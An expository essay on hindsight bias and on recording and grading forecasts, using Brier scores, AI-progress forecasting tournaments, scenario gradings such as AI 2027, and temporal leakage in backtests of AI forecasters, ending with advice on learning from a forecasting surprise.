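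Vague claims are more likely to be true than precise ones. "AI will change how programmers work" is safer than a forecast of what share of code AI will write in a given year, and it may be useful enough for someone choosing a career. A forecaster who knows only the general direction should not invent a date to look rigorous.

These are good reasons not to write 23%, but instead of "could" she can write "somewhere between 10% and 40%," which shows both her estimate and how rough it is. The wider the range, the less she can learn from a single outcome, and Lifland's interval from 2026 to beyond 2050 will take decades to test fully. If she can't give even a range, she can say that she doesn't know, as Kent wanted officers to do with "possible," but she can't then claim to have predicted whatever happens.

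## Dated records and the scoring of AI predictions

Even if the airline forecaster wrote "between 10% and 40%", she and her critics could still disagree about the outcome. If the airline stops flying in December and files for bankruptcy in January, they can dispute whether it failed that year. If a rival buys it days before it would have run out of money, they can dispute whether it failed at all.

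### What a record needs

A better entry would read: "I give a 20% chance that the airline will file for bankruptcy protection between January 1 and December 31. Court filings will settle it. A takeover counts as no." This entry has exact wording, a probability, a time period and *resolution criteria*, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether a forecast came true. She should also name a judge for cases she didn't think of, preferably someone who doesn't care whether she was right. The judge matters far more for a forecast that AI will "transform" a profession than for a bankruptcy, which a court records.

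A forecaster who records a prediction in January has to be able to show that she wrote it then and hasn't changed it since. The simplest way is to email it to a critic. If she publishes it, a web archive can keep a dated copy. Forecasting platforms store each forecast with the time it was made and the criteria for judging the question.

A forecaster who wants to keep a forecast secret for a while can publish its *cryptographic hash*, a short string of characters that a function computes from the text. Changing one comma produces a completely different string, and nobody can practically work backward from the string to the text. If she publishes the string in January and the text in December, anyone can run the function on the text and check whether the strings match. She should add some random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise a reader could try "20%", "21%" and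 so on until one matched.

Publishing the hash of a forecast proves that the text existed at that time, but a forecaster could publish hashes of a hundred different forecasts and reveal only the one that came true. Readers therefore also need to know how many forecasts she made.

### The Brier score

The usual way to grade a probability is the *Brier score*, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 for weather forecasts. Calibration Ledger's *Methodology* gives the formula for a single yes-or-no forecast:

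score = (*p* − *o*)²

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. The airline forecaster wrote 20% and the airline failed, so her score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. If she instead scores the 50% she remembers saying, she gets (0.5 − 1)² = 0.25, which is about three-fifths lower.

A single score is weak evidence of a forecaster's skill, so graders average over many forecasts. A forecaster might give a 20% chance to each of fifty events, see twenty of them happen, and later remember having given 50% to those twenty and 10% to the rest. Her real average Brier score is 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 she would have got by answering 50% every time. The forecasts she remembers would average 0.11, which would make her look excellent.

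Under the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasters get their best expected score by writing the probability they believe. A forecaster who thinks the chance is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 from writing 20%, 0.17 from writing 10% and 0.25 from writing 50%.

The Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are, so it is a poor way to compare people who answered different ones. The forecasting platform Metaculus disputed a claim that its record on yes-or-no questions about AI was "near chance". It replied that the claim relied either on a small subset of its questions or on treating a Brier score of 0.207 as equivalent to a coin flip. Metaculus is right that 0.207 is better than a coin flip, since forecasting 50% every time scores 0.25. But if only 30% of the events in a set happen, forecasting 30% every time scores 0.21 without any knowledge of the individual questions. That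 constant forecast is the right benchmark, and it is harder to beat than a coin flip.

### What people expected of AI

The best-documented forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people made predictions between June and October 2022. Some were subject experts and others were *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the probabilities each group had given to what AI then achieved.

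| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts did better on these four outcomes, but the outcomes are not independent tests, because someone who underestimated AI progress in general would have got all of them wrong. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both overestimated progress in climate technology. The experts' median forecast for carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024 was 0.60 million tons, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual figure was 0.01 million.

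Individual forecasters in the tournament also failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suits such formulas. The median of everyone's forecasts did much better than a typical individual, but did not beat the formula that extended the trend.

A second set of forecasts covers a single year. The AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, invited its readers to predict where AI would stand at the end of 2025, and 421 people did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reviewed the results.

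| Measure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

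These forecasters were enthusiasts, half of whom expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the question, because the organizers' starting figure of $4.7 billion used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 rather than December. The right figure was about $6.4 billion. Many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, but even tripling the right figure would have given $19.2 billion, which is far too low.

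Another possible excuse was that people had confused annualized revenue, the current month's revenue multiplied by 12, with the total for the year. Epoch AI could check this because the organizers had also collected written reasons. Of the 33 reasons for the revenue forecasts, nine referred to annualized revenue, two clearly meant the full year, and 22 were too vague to tell. This evidence is thin, but without the written reasons Epoch AI would have had to rely on what people remembered thinking.

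Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed 18 months of forecasts by several groups and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most. AI researchers underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

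Todd included his own forecasts, some of them formal entries on a forecasting panel he joined in August 2025. He predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, higher than most of the panel, but it reached 94% by September 2026. He also gave a 7% chance to AI solving a mathematical problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2027. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86 on that question. Of his five panel forecasts, three were within his stated range and two were much too slow.

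A claim about "almost everyone" still depends on which forecasters are counted. The AI Digest's readers forecast a score of 40% on FrontierMath for the end of 2025, which was within one percentage point of the result. Todd, one of the bolder members of his panel, expected a lower score a full year later.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) uses a different kind of score for the month-by-month scenario AI 2027, comparing how fast each measure moved with its pace in the story. The scenario's disputed year hardly affects this score. In the story, the leading company was worth $500 billion by June 2025, about two months after the scenario was published. OpenAI reached that value in October, about six months after publication, so by a simple count of months its valuation rose at roughly a third of the predicted pace. Its revenue,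 however, was about $20 billion, compared with a predicted $18 billion.

They estimated that overall progress was about 65% of the predicted pace, and judged that most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. But the 65% depends on how they combined the measures. Averaging categories gave between 58% and 66%. Averaging the 15 individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, because seven of the 15 concerned computing power, which had grown mostly as predicted. They preferred the lower figures because they thought computing power deserved less weight. That choice was reasonable and did not favor them, but they made it after seeing the results.

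METR, an organization that tests AI systems, estimates the length of the coding tasks that AI can complete with 80% reliability. The grading reports that progress on this measure was 1.04 times the pace of a trajectory from the authors' own model, but 0.66 times the pace of the one in their published graph, which contained an error. A critic can fairly hold them to the graph that readers saw, but the first figure is a better test of the model.

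In August 2026 the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, but it also dropped some older predictions from the grading, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, where real progress had fallen well short of the scenario. Its authors also wondered whether they should have chosen a better measure of public concern about AI, which was their largest error. Dropping expired predictions makes sense for measuring how fast AI is moving now, but less sense for judging how good the forecasters were.

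The next update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), went the other way. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this one measure five months ahead of the scenario. All of them now expected AI that could replace the best human researchers to arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slowed down.

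The dated forecasts show that the authors had not been right from the start, although a reader could easily take the post's full title, which says that this will happen in 2027 "after all", as a claim that they had. Less than three months earlier, the boldest of their models had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November. The authors report this themselves and call the acceleration "very unexpected". The estimate that surprised them is also uncertain, since METR would not have been surprised by any rate from 1.3 to three times the historical one.

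### Why ledgers disagree

By September 2026, the AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five of the eleven forecasts it tracked, only one of which had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's remark that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years and Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Someone who read only this page would conclude that people exaggerate what AI will do, the opposite of what they would conclude from reading only Todd.

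Much of the difference comes from which claims each side picked. The Ledger's editors say they log the "loudest" public predictions. A prediction usually becomes loud by being bold, so the set contains few cautious forecasts that turned out too low. Todd compared typical forecasts by several groups, and these can be too slow even if the most famous forecasts are too fast.

The scoring adds to the gap. A grader who checks deadlines counts an event that arrives eight months late as a miss, but Todd sees a small error in a forecast that was roughly right. The annual State of AI Report (2026), which has published predictions for the following year since 2018, has many misses of this kind. In 2023 it predicted that somebody would spend more than $1 billion training a single model. It marked this as a miss a year later and says that it has since happened. The report defends the strict grading on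 the ground that it must be possible for a forecast to be wrong about timing.

They also count 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among 69 graded forecasts, so their success rate depends on how partial hits are scored. It is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if a partial hit counts as half, and 67% if it counts in full. For the ten predictions they made in 2025, with two hits and five partial hits, the same rules give 20%, 45% and 70%. These rates can't be judged against a 50% baseline, because many of the predictions concerned unusual events. A Brier score can't be calculated either, because they gave no probabilities.

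The date of grading also affects the score. Suppose forecasters predict that 100 events will happen between 2026 and 2030, and half of them do, spread evenly over the five years. By the end of 2027, 20 have happened. A grader can mark these as hits but can't yet mark any misses, because every deadline is still three years away, so the score is 20 out of 20. A hostile grader who counts the other 80 as misses gets 20%. The true figure, 50%, won't be available until 2031.

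*How did Leopold do?* is a March 2026 review of the forecasts of Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted human-level AI by 2027. The review called revenue the clearest miss, because Aschenbrenner had predicted a rate of $100 billion a year by mid-2026 and the best figure was $60 billion. Commenters objected that mid-2026 had not arrived. By Todd's count, OpenAI and Anthropic together reached $100 billion in July. If their revenues can be added together, the revenue forecast was close to correct.

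AI 2027 had a similar problem with the words "mid 2025". wingspan (2025), in *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule*, judged in July that coding agents were behind. Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's authors, mostly agreed, but commented that he had meant the end of August and had never made that clear. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) looked at the situation at the end of September and found the mid-2025 predictions "substantially vindicated" and about one month late. But in the AI 2027 authors' own grading, the best score on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025 was 74.5%, compared with the 85% they had predicted.

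The *AI 2027 tracker* (2026), an independent project, has followed 53 predictions from the scenario and sorted them into six categories. Its April results can be accurately summarized by three different percentages, depending on which predictions are counted. Its author counted 27 (51%) as confirmed, ahead or on track, but only 14 (26%) were confirmed. Leaving out the nine that nobody could test yet would raise the 51% to 61%.

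### What a record cannot prevent

Someone who updates a forecast often will eventually have one that looks good in hindsight. Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 to December 2030, and by November 2026 he expected it sooner again. If AGI arrives in 2029, an admirer can cite the first forecast and a critic the second, and both citations will have an accurate date and link. The fair method is to score every forecast over the whole period it stood, but this takes more work than quoting one.

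Graders can also judge an old prediction by a criterion it didn't contain. Hinton predicted that deep learning would do better than radiologists. The Ledger tested whether AI had displaced them, and marked the prediction as a miss because the number of American radiologists had grown by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. That growth is strong evidence against Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists, but much weaker evidence about whether software reads scans better than people do, since hospitals could go on hiring even if it did. Hinton may well have been wrong about the software too.

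The Ledger's one success is Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction of an AI gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad, but he had committed only to a probability of 16% or more. If he meant 16%, his Brier score was 0.71. That is better than Paul Christiano, whose 8% scored 0.85, but a list of hits and misses makes a forecaster who thought an event unlikely look as if they had expected it.

Dario Amodei said in early 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. *2025 in AI predictions* marked this "false in the relevant sense" and added that the number of lines was not a relevant measure. A commenter asked whether it was clear what Amodei had meant. A share of lines is probably the most natural reading of "90 percent of the code", even if it is a poor measure of programming. A well-meaning grader who chooses a more meaningful measure after the date has passed can end up scoring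 a different forecast from the one that was made.

Choosing how to read a prediction is especially open to hindsight bias because the grader knows what happened. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) tries to allow for this. Aschenbrenner had written that open-source AI would fade, and by mid-2026 open models were about three to six months behind the best private ones. On a narrow reading he was right, since the very best models were still private. The grader instead used the reading a careful person would have taken away in 2024, and marked the prediction wrong. The grader also stated in advance that a gap of more than about 18 months, lasting for two generations of models, would change his mind.

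Announcing the second rule in advance prevents him from moving the line later. The first rule is harder to follow, because he has to imagine reading the essay without knowing what happened, which Fischhoff's students could not do. The Ledger has two AI models check some of its verdicts blind. They are not allowed to see the editors' verdict, but they still need to be given the outcome, so this check can catch careless mistakes better than hindsight bias. A grader could avoid the problem by having someone who doesn't know what happened write the criteria from the original wording, though such a person may be hard to find for famous predictions about AI.

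Even forecasters who grade themselves severely can misjudge whether a prediction has failed. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), the author says she had predicted that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. That summer she decided the prediction had clearly failed, but when she looked more closely, she found that the result was more ambiguous.

### When the forecaster is an AI model

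Researchers who test AI models as forecasters face much the same problem as jurors and historians. Waiting for the answers to thousands of new questions would take years, so they often use *backtests*, in which they ask a model about past events and tell it to answer as of a date before those events happened. But a model that learned from text written after that date may have read the answer. A model trained on text up to June 2026 and told to answer as of January 2025 can easily "predict" that AI will win an Olympiad gold medal that summer.

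A model may do well on past questions because its training data included the answers, which researchers call *temporal leakage*. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) defines the size of the leakage as the average amount by which a backtest understates the error the model would have without it. Suppose a model has a Brier score of 0.10 on questions settled before its training ended and 0.18 on those settled afterward. If the questions were equally hard, leakage accounts for the difference of 0.08. Because one set may have been harder, the paper measures difficulty independently of the model, for example with human forecasts made at the time.

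*TEMPO* (2026) cites earlier findings that neither standard training nor telling a model to ignore what it learned later keeps that knowledge out of its answers. The people Fischhoff asked to set an outcome aside could not do so either, though the causes may differ. *TEMPO* uses reinforcement learning to reward the model first for making no claims about anything after a chosen date, and only then for forecasting well.

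*All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) proposes a way to detect leaked information in AI forecasts. The method breaks a model's explanation into claims, works out when each became known, and estimates how much each contributed to the forecast. A leaked fact that barely affects the forecast then counts for less than one that decides it. Because the method examines only what the model writes, it can miss a leaked outcome that influences the forecast without appearing in the explanation.

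Search engines are another source of leaks. Researchers can restrict a search to pages published before a certain date, but dates on web pages are unreliable, and a page first published in 2024 may contain a paragraph added in 2026.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) explains that the choice of questions can reveal their answers. If researchers generate questions from later news reports, a company that shut down in 2024 will rarely appear in questions about 2025, although a forecaster in early 2024 might have been asked many questions about its plans. A model can therefore score well by assuming that any company it is asked about survived. Questions with distant deadlines reveal even more. If a tester in 2026 includes "Will this minister resign before 2030?" in a set of questions with known answers, the answer must be yes, since nobody could yet know that it was no.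 The same asymmetry inflates the share of hits in a record of predictions scored before their deadlines. The proposed remedy is to use only questions for which every possible answer could already have been confirmed.

Karger, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, avoid leakage by asking only about events whose outcomes nobody knows when the model submits its forecast, so they must wait for the outcomes before scoring the forecasts.

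### Whether AI forecasters misremember

No study seems to have asked people who forecast AI to recall their recorded forecasts without looking them up. The gradings above measure only the accuracy of the forecasts. The idea that AI forecasters have hindsight bias is inferred from studies of other groups, such as the students who forecast the outcomes of Nixon's trips and the political experts whom Tetlock followed for twenty years. The inference is reasonable, since political experts also deal with rare events and slow feedback, but nobody knows how large the bias is among AI forecasters.

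The 2022 tournament would make a good test. The organizers have the original forecasts of 169 people, and 134 of the 172 questions were still unresolved in mid-2025, so those could serve as the control items that the memory design needs. If superforecasters now recall giving the Olympiad gold medal a 15% chance instead of 2.3%, while their errors in recalling forecasts on the open questions have no consistent direction, the difference would be hard to explain except by hindsight. The control questions should not be about AI, because people surprised by its progress may have changed their minds about the open questions too.

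## What hindsight bias costs in learning, and what reduces it

A recall test on the 2022 tournament could show that AI forecasters misremember their forecasts, but not that this harms them. Fischhoff argued in 1975 that such errors matter because people use the past to test the rules by which they interpret and predict events. If they underestimate how often the past surprised them, they put those rules through "inordinately weak tests" and find little reason to change them.

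### How a false memory protects a bad theory

Suppose an analyst is choosing between two theories about airlines. Theory A is that an airline with full planes rarely fails, and theory B is that heavy debts usually make an airline fail. For an indebted airline with full planes, A implies a 10% chance of failure within the year and B implies 60%. The airline fails. Eliezer Yudkowsky's post *Hindsight Bias* argues that the test of a model is how much probability it assigned to what happened. The failure was six times as likely under B as under A, so an analyst who had been 80% confident in A should now be only 40% confident.

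If she instead remembers A as having implied a 40% chance, the failure favors B by only 1.5 to one, and she stays 73% confident in A. She can make this mistake honestly, because once she knows about the failure, she will find reasons why full planes did not prevent it, and she may come to think those reasons were always part of theory A.

Her memory of what B implied may shift too, but that does not restore the test. Fischhoff and Beyth's line for the Nixon forecasts would turn 10% into about 58% and 60% into about 76%, which reduces the ratio between them from 6 to 1.3. Hindsight raises the remembered probabilities of unlikely outcomes the most, so the forecasts that should count most against a theory change the most.

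Repeated over many events, the error can not only weaken the test but also make the analyst more confident in the wrong theory. Suppose she follows ten such airlines, and six fail and four survive, just as B implies. Each survival favors A by 2.25 to one, because A implied a 90% chance of it and B only 40%. If the ten results are independent, together they favor B by about 1,800 to one. But if she remembers A as having implied a 40% chance of failure for each airline that failed, and remembers the other forecasts correctly, the same ten results favor A by 2.25 to one. The example assumes that her memory is distorted only for events that happened, which exaggerates a real pattern. The students who forecast Nixon's trips misremembered their forecasts more consistently for events that happened than for events that did not.

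Fischhoff's argument also assumes that people would change their minds if they remembered correctly, but some would not. Tetlock's experts found excuses for failures they could not deny. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* cites the philosophers of science Imre Lakatos and Paul Feyerabend, who thought that science sometimes advances because researchers stubbornly keep a theory that the evidence seems to have refuted. Unlike the analyst who remembers 40%, though, these researchers know that there is a problem and can work on it.

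### What it does to later decisions

Investors learn how risky their investments are largely by noticing how far prices depart from what they expected. Suppose a share rises or falls by 10% each month and nobody can predict which. An investor who always expects no change is wrong by 10 points a month. If she later remembers having expected half of each movement, she will think her errors were only 5 points and the share half as risky as it is.

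Biais and Weber (2008), in *Hindsight bias, risk perception and investment performance*, built a mathematical model with this implication and tested it. Among 67 students at Mannheim, hindsight bias lowered estimates of volatility, the usual measure of how much a price moves. Among 85 investment bankers in London and Frankfurt, those with more bias performed worse, even after Biais and Weber allowed for differences in location, information, overconfidence and experience. In a passage quoted in *The Indomitable Investor*, they suggest that biased traders fail to recognize that their view of the market was wrong and so keep losing positions too long, which is an example of Fischhoff's weak test. The bankers' result is a correlation, so some other weakness could have caused both the bias and the poor performance.

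Success might also strengthen the bias. In *Earnings and hindsight bias*, Chelley-Steeley, Kluger and Steeley (2015) had 45 business students estimate the probability of events in the next two weeks, such as Rome being hotter than Madrid. The students then priced claims that paid out if the events happened. Two weeks later, with their earnings in front of them, they tried to recall their original probabilities. The recalled probabilities had better Brier scores than the original ones, and the improvement was about 0.04 larger for events on which a student had earned at least 80 of a possible 100 trading dollars. Cutoffs of 50 or 60 showed no reliable difference.

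Part of this may come from the events rather than the earnings, because the claims paid out only on events that happened, and memory shifts more for those. But if success does strengthen the bias, the most successful bankers should have had more of it. They had less, so this kind of reverse causation can't explain what Biais and Weber found.

A person who overrates her own foresight may also undervalue other people's. Danz, Kübler and colleagues (2015), in *On the Failure of Hindsight-Biased Principals to Delegate Optimally*, ran an online experiment during the 2010 soccer World Cup. Participants predicted results, later recalled their predictions, and played a game in which they could delegate. Those with hindsight bias more often made the wrong choice about delegating. For example, a manager who believes she would have predicted most of last year's market correctly sees little reason to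 pay someone who knows the market better.

*Never underestimate your opponent* (Danz, 2020) provides the best causal evidence because its experiment varied what people knew. Participants saw some of their competitors' past performance and then chose between a fixed rate for each piece of work and a tournament. Some also had information that became available only after the fact. Danz concludes that hindsight bias makes people rate themselves too highly against their rivals and enter competitions too often. Someone who has seen the solution to a problem can easily mistake a rival's reasonable error for a lack of ability.

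The experiments with sugar showed that people with hindsight bias can still improve their new estimates while misremembering their old ones. But a forecaster who misremembers her estimates will not learn how often she is wrong. That matters when she decides how wide to make her ranges, how much to stake on a forecast, or whether to ask somebody else. Decisions of these kinds suffered in the experiments on volatility and delegation.

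### Why warnings fail

Fischhoff concludes in *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* that telling people about the bias, which would be the easiest remedy, has no discernible effect.

In a legal experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), which Yudkowsky describes, warning people about hindsight bias barely reduced it. Participants considered a city that had decided not to hire someone to watch its drawbridge, which could become blocked and cause a flood. The instructions defined the city as negligent if the foreseeable chance of a flood was above 10%. Among people who knew only what the city had known, 24% thought precautions were necessary. Among people who also knew that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. The figure was 56% in a third group, who knew about the flood but were explicitly told to avoid hindsight bias. Mandel's warnings did not help people judging patents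 either.

People who are warned about hindsight bias learn which way they are likely to err but not by how much. A juror who believes a flood had a 25% chance of happening, and who knows that hindsight has probably raised her estimate, still can't tell whether the right figure is 20% or 5%. To find out, she would have to imagine not knowing about the flood, which she cannot do.

Discussing a past decision with other people does not seem to reduce hindsight bias much. Bukszar and Connolly (1988) had business students review a company's strategic decision and found that group discussion did not help. Everyone in the group knows the outcome, so members can easily confirm one another's impression that it was predictable. Organizations that fear surprises often appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* notes that these people tend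 either to give in to the group or to be shut out of it.

### Arguing for a different outcome

Making people explain how things could have gone otherwise works better. In 1977, Slovic and Fischhoff had people read descriptions of experiments. Readers who had to explain how an experiment could have produced the opposite result still showed hindsight bias, but less of it.

Arkes, Faust and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, tested a similar exercise on 194 neuropsychologists. They all read a case history with three possible diagnoses. Some learned which diagnosis was correct and then gave the probabilities they thought they would have given without knowing it. Fewer showed the bias if they also had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might be correct. This takes a minute or two and gives the rejected diagnoses some of the attention a doctor would give them before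 knowing the answer.

Asking for more reasons why an event could have ended differently can undo the benefit, because ideas soon become hard to find. *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research* (Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002) found this effect in judgments of the Gurka war. Listing two thoughts about a different ending made that ending seem more likely, but listing ten made it seem less likely. A reviewer using this method should therefore stop after two or three good reasons, or remember that running out of ideas after the fourth is normal.

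The alternative also has to be easy to imagine. Hirt and colleagues (2004) asked people to consider which team might win a division in professional basketball. Imagining that a different strong team would win reduced the bias in their judgments, and the effect carried over to questions about football and television comedies. Imagining a win by a weak team helped less. The benefit appeared only among people who enjoy thinking hard, so it may not extend to a jury or a busy review board.

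Munnich and colleagues ran two experiments, with 112 online workers and 166 psychology students. Participants read about four research projects, such as one on whether watching television at a young age delays language. Some did not know the results, some did, and some also read an explanation of them. Everyone then explained how the research could have come out differently, and rated how surprising the result was and how likely it was to hold up if someone repeated the study. There was little sign of hindsight bias in either experiment. Munnich and colleagues speculate that explaining the alternative outcome removed it.

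That is possible, but every participant did the exercise, so there was no control group for measuring its effect on bias. The first experiment also had only about 37 people in each group, which gave it about a 40% chance of detecting a typical hindsight effect in any one comparison.

Even when an exercise of this kind works, it moves a judgment away from the outcome but does not show how far the judgment should move. Tetlock and Lebow found that people who imagine alternatives in detail can come to judge them too likely.

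### Going back to what people knew

*For Those Condemned to Study the Past* recommends looking for records of the uncertainty people faced at the time, such as a notebook listing the shares an investor considered before choosing one. It also describes how Douglas Freeman, the biographer of the Confederate general Robert E. Lee, tried not to know about anything that happened after the period of Lee's life he was writing about. This method is limited because every American reader, and presumably Freeman, already knew that Lee surrendered at Appomattox.

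A reviewer can get around hindsight bias by disguising the old evidence, as Fischhoff suggested doing with the prison warden's case. *Coping with Hindsight Bias in the Field* (Gordon, 2014) describes an exercise used to train Israeli intelligence officers. The cadets receive reports much like those available before Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in October 1973, altered enough to disguise their origin, and estimate the likelihood of an attack. Although Israelis commonly remember that war as a gross intelligence failure and these officers study its lessons, the cadets fail to predict the attack year after year.

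Gordon heard about the exercise from colleagues who had served in the intelligence corps, so there are no figures to check. The cadets are also less experienced than the analysts of 1973, and an instructor who knows the outcome chose the reports. Still, the exercise tests whether the attack was obvious much more directly than another inquiry could.

Disguising a case reduces hindsight bias when people judge others, but forecasters judging themselves need a dated record of their forecasts. They have to reread that record, because writing it gives little protection by itself.

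### Forecasting research before the results are in

When a study appears, readers often say they already knew the answer, and there is usually no way to check. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed in *Predict Science to Improve Science* that researchers routinely collect predictions of a study's results before anyone knows them.

Suppose a tutoring program raises test scores by 2 points. A reviewer may call the result unsurprising because everyone knows such programs do little. If the median forecast from fifty education researchers before the study was a gain of 8 points, the reviewer is wrong about what everyone knew. A finding of no effect is also more important when most experts expected a large effect than when nobody expected one, and journals might be more willing to publish it if they could see the forecasts. Predictions can also help researchers decide which of several programs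 to test.

In an earlier project, DellaVigna and Pope asked 208 academics to predict how well 15 incentives would motivate online workers in a simple typing task. The average of the forecasts was fairly accurate, and more accurate than 96% of the individual forecasters. More senior or more frequently cited academics were no more accurate than the rest. An academic who remembers expecting the result is therefore probably remembering a better forecast than most of the group made.

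Collecting forecasts lets other people check a claim that a result was obvious, as long as the forecasters answered before they heard any rumors of the result. It doesn't stop a reader from feeling that the result was obvious. It also measures only what those fifty experts expected, and another fifty might have predicted 4 points.

### Learning too much from one surprise

A forecaster who has trained herself to notice surprises can overreact to them. If she gives a 10% chance to each of fifty events and is perfectly calibrated, about five will happen. Each will feel like a failure, and if she changes her method every time, she will abandon a good one.

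The likelihood ratio determines how far she should shift her confidence. Suppose she starts out 90% confident in theory A, because it has served her well for years, and then sees an event that had a 10% chance under A and a 60% chance under B. Her confidence in A should fall to 60%. A second such event should reduce it to 20%, which is a reason to replace A with B.

This calculation requires theory B to have existed before the event. If she invents it afterward, she can make it fit perfectly, and the six-to-one ratio means very little. *For Those Condemned to Study the Past* compares such a theory to a suit cut so closely to one person in one pose that it fits nobody else, or even the same person once he breathes out.

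People also tend to draw lessons that are too narrow. Yudkowsky gives the example of American regulators banning box cutters from airplanes after September 11, as if the problem had been the lack of that one precaution. Roese and Vohs describe a manager who hires someone with good references and has to dismiss him after a year. Her superiors then find "warning signs" that they think she should have noticed. If the company starts rejecting applicants who show those signs, without checking how many of its best employees showed them too, it may end up with worse staff.

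### After a surprise about AI

Suppose that in August 2025 a forecaster predicted that AI would score about 30% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. By September 2026 the best score was 94%. She wants to learn from her error.

She should start by guessing what is in the record before she opens it. The gap between her guess and the 30% may persuade her more than any warning. The record should also contain her reasons. Otherwise she will have to guess at them, knowing the score of 94%.

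Next she has to name the belief that failed. She may have assumed that scores would keep rising at the previous year's pace, that the hardest problems needed ideas existing methods could not supply, or that companies would put little effort into mathematics. If she concludes only that she underestimated AI, she won't know which belief to change. Her other forecasts can help her find out. If AI progressed as she expected in coding and office work, the mistake probably concerned mathematics, and raising all her forecasts would be an overreaction. If AI beat her forecasts everywhere, the mistake was more general.

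Finally, she should write down what the old and corrected beliefs each imply about something nobody knows yet. If both give the same answer, she has not really changed her mind. Suppose she decides she was wrong about the general pace of progress. The old belief might give a 10% chance that AI will pass some threshold in biology by the end of 2027, and the new one 60%. If AI passes it, the result will favor the new belief by six to one, and if not, it will favor the old one by 2.25 to one. Having both forecasts on paper will make it harder for her to decide afterward that she had expected the result.
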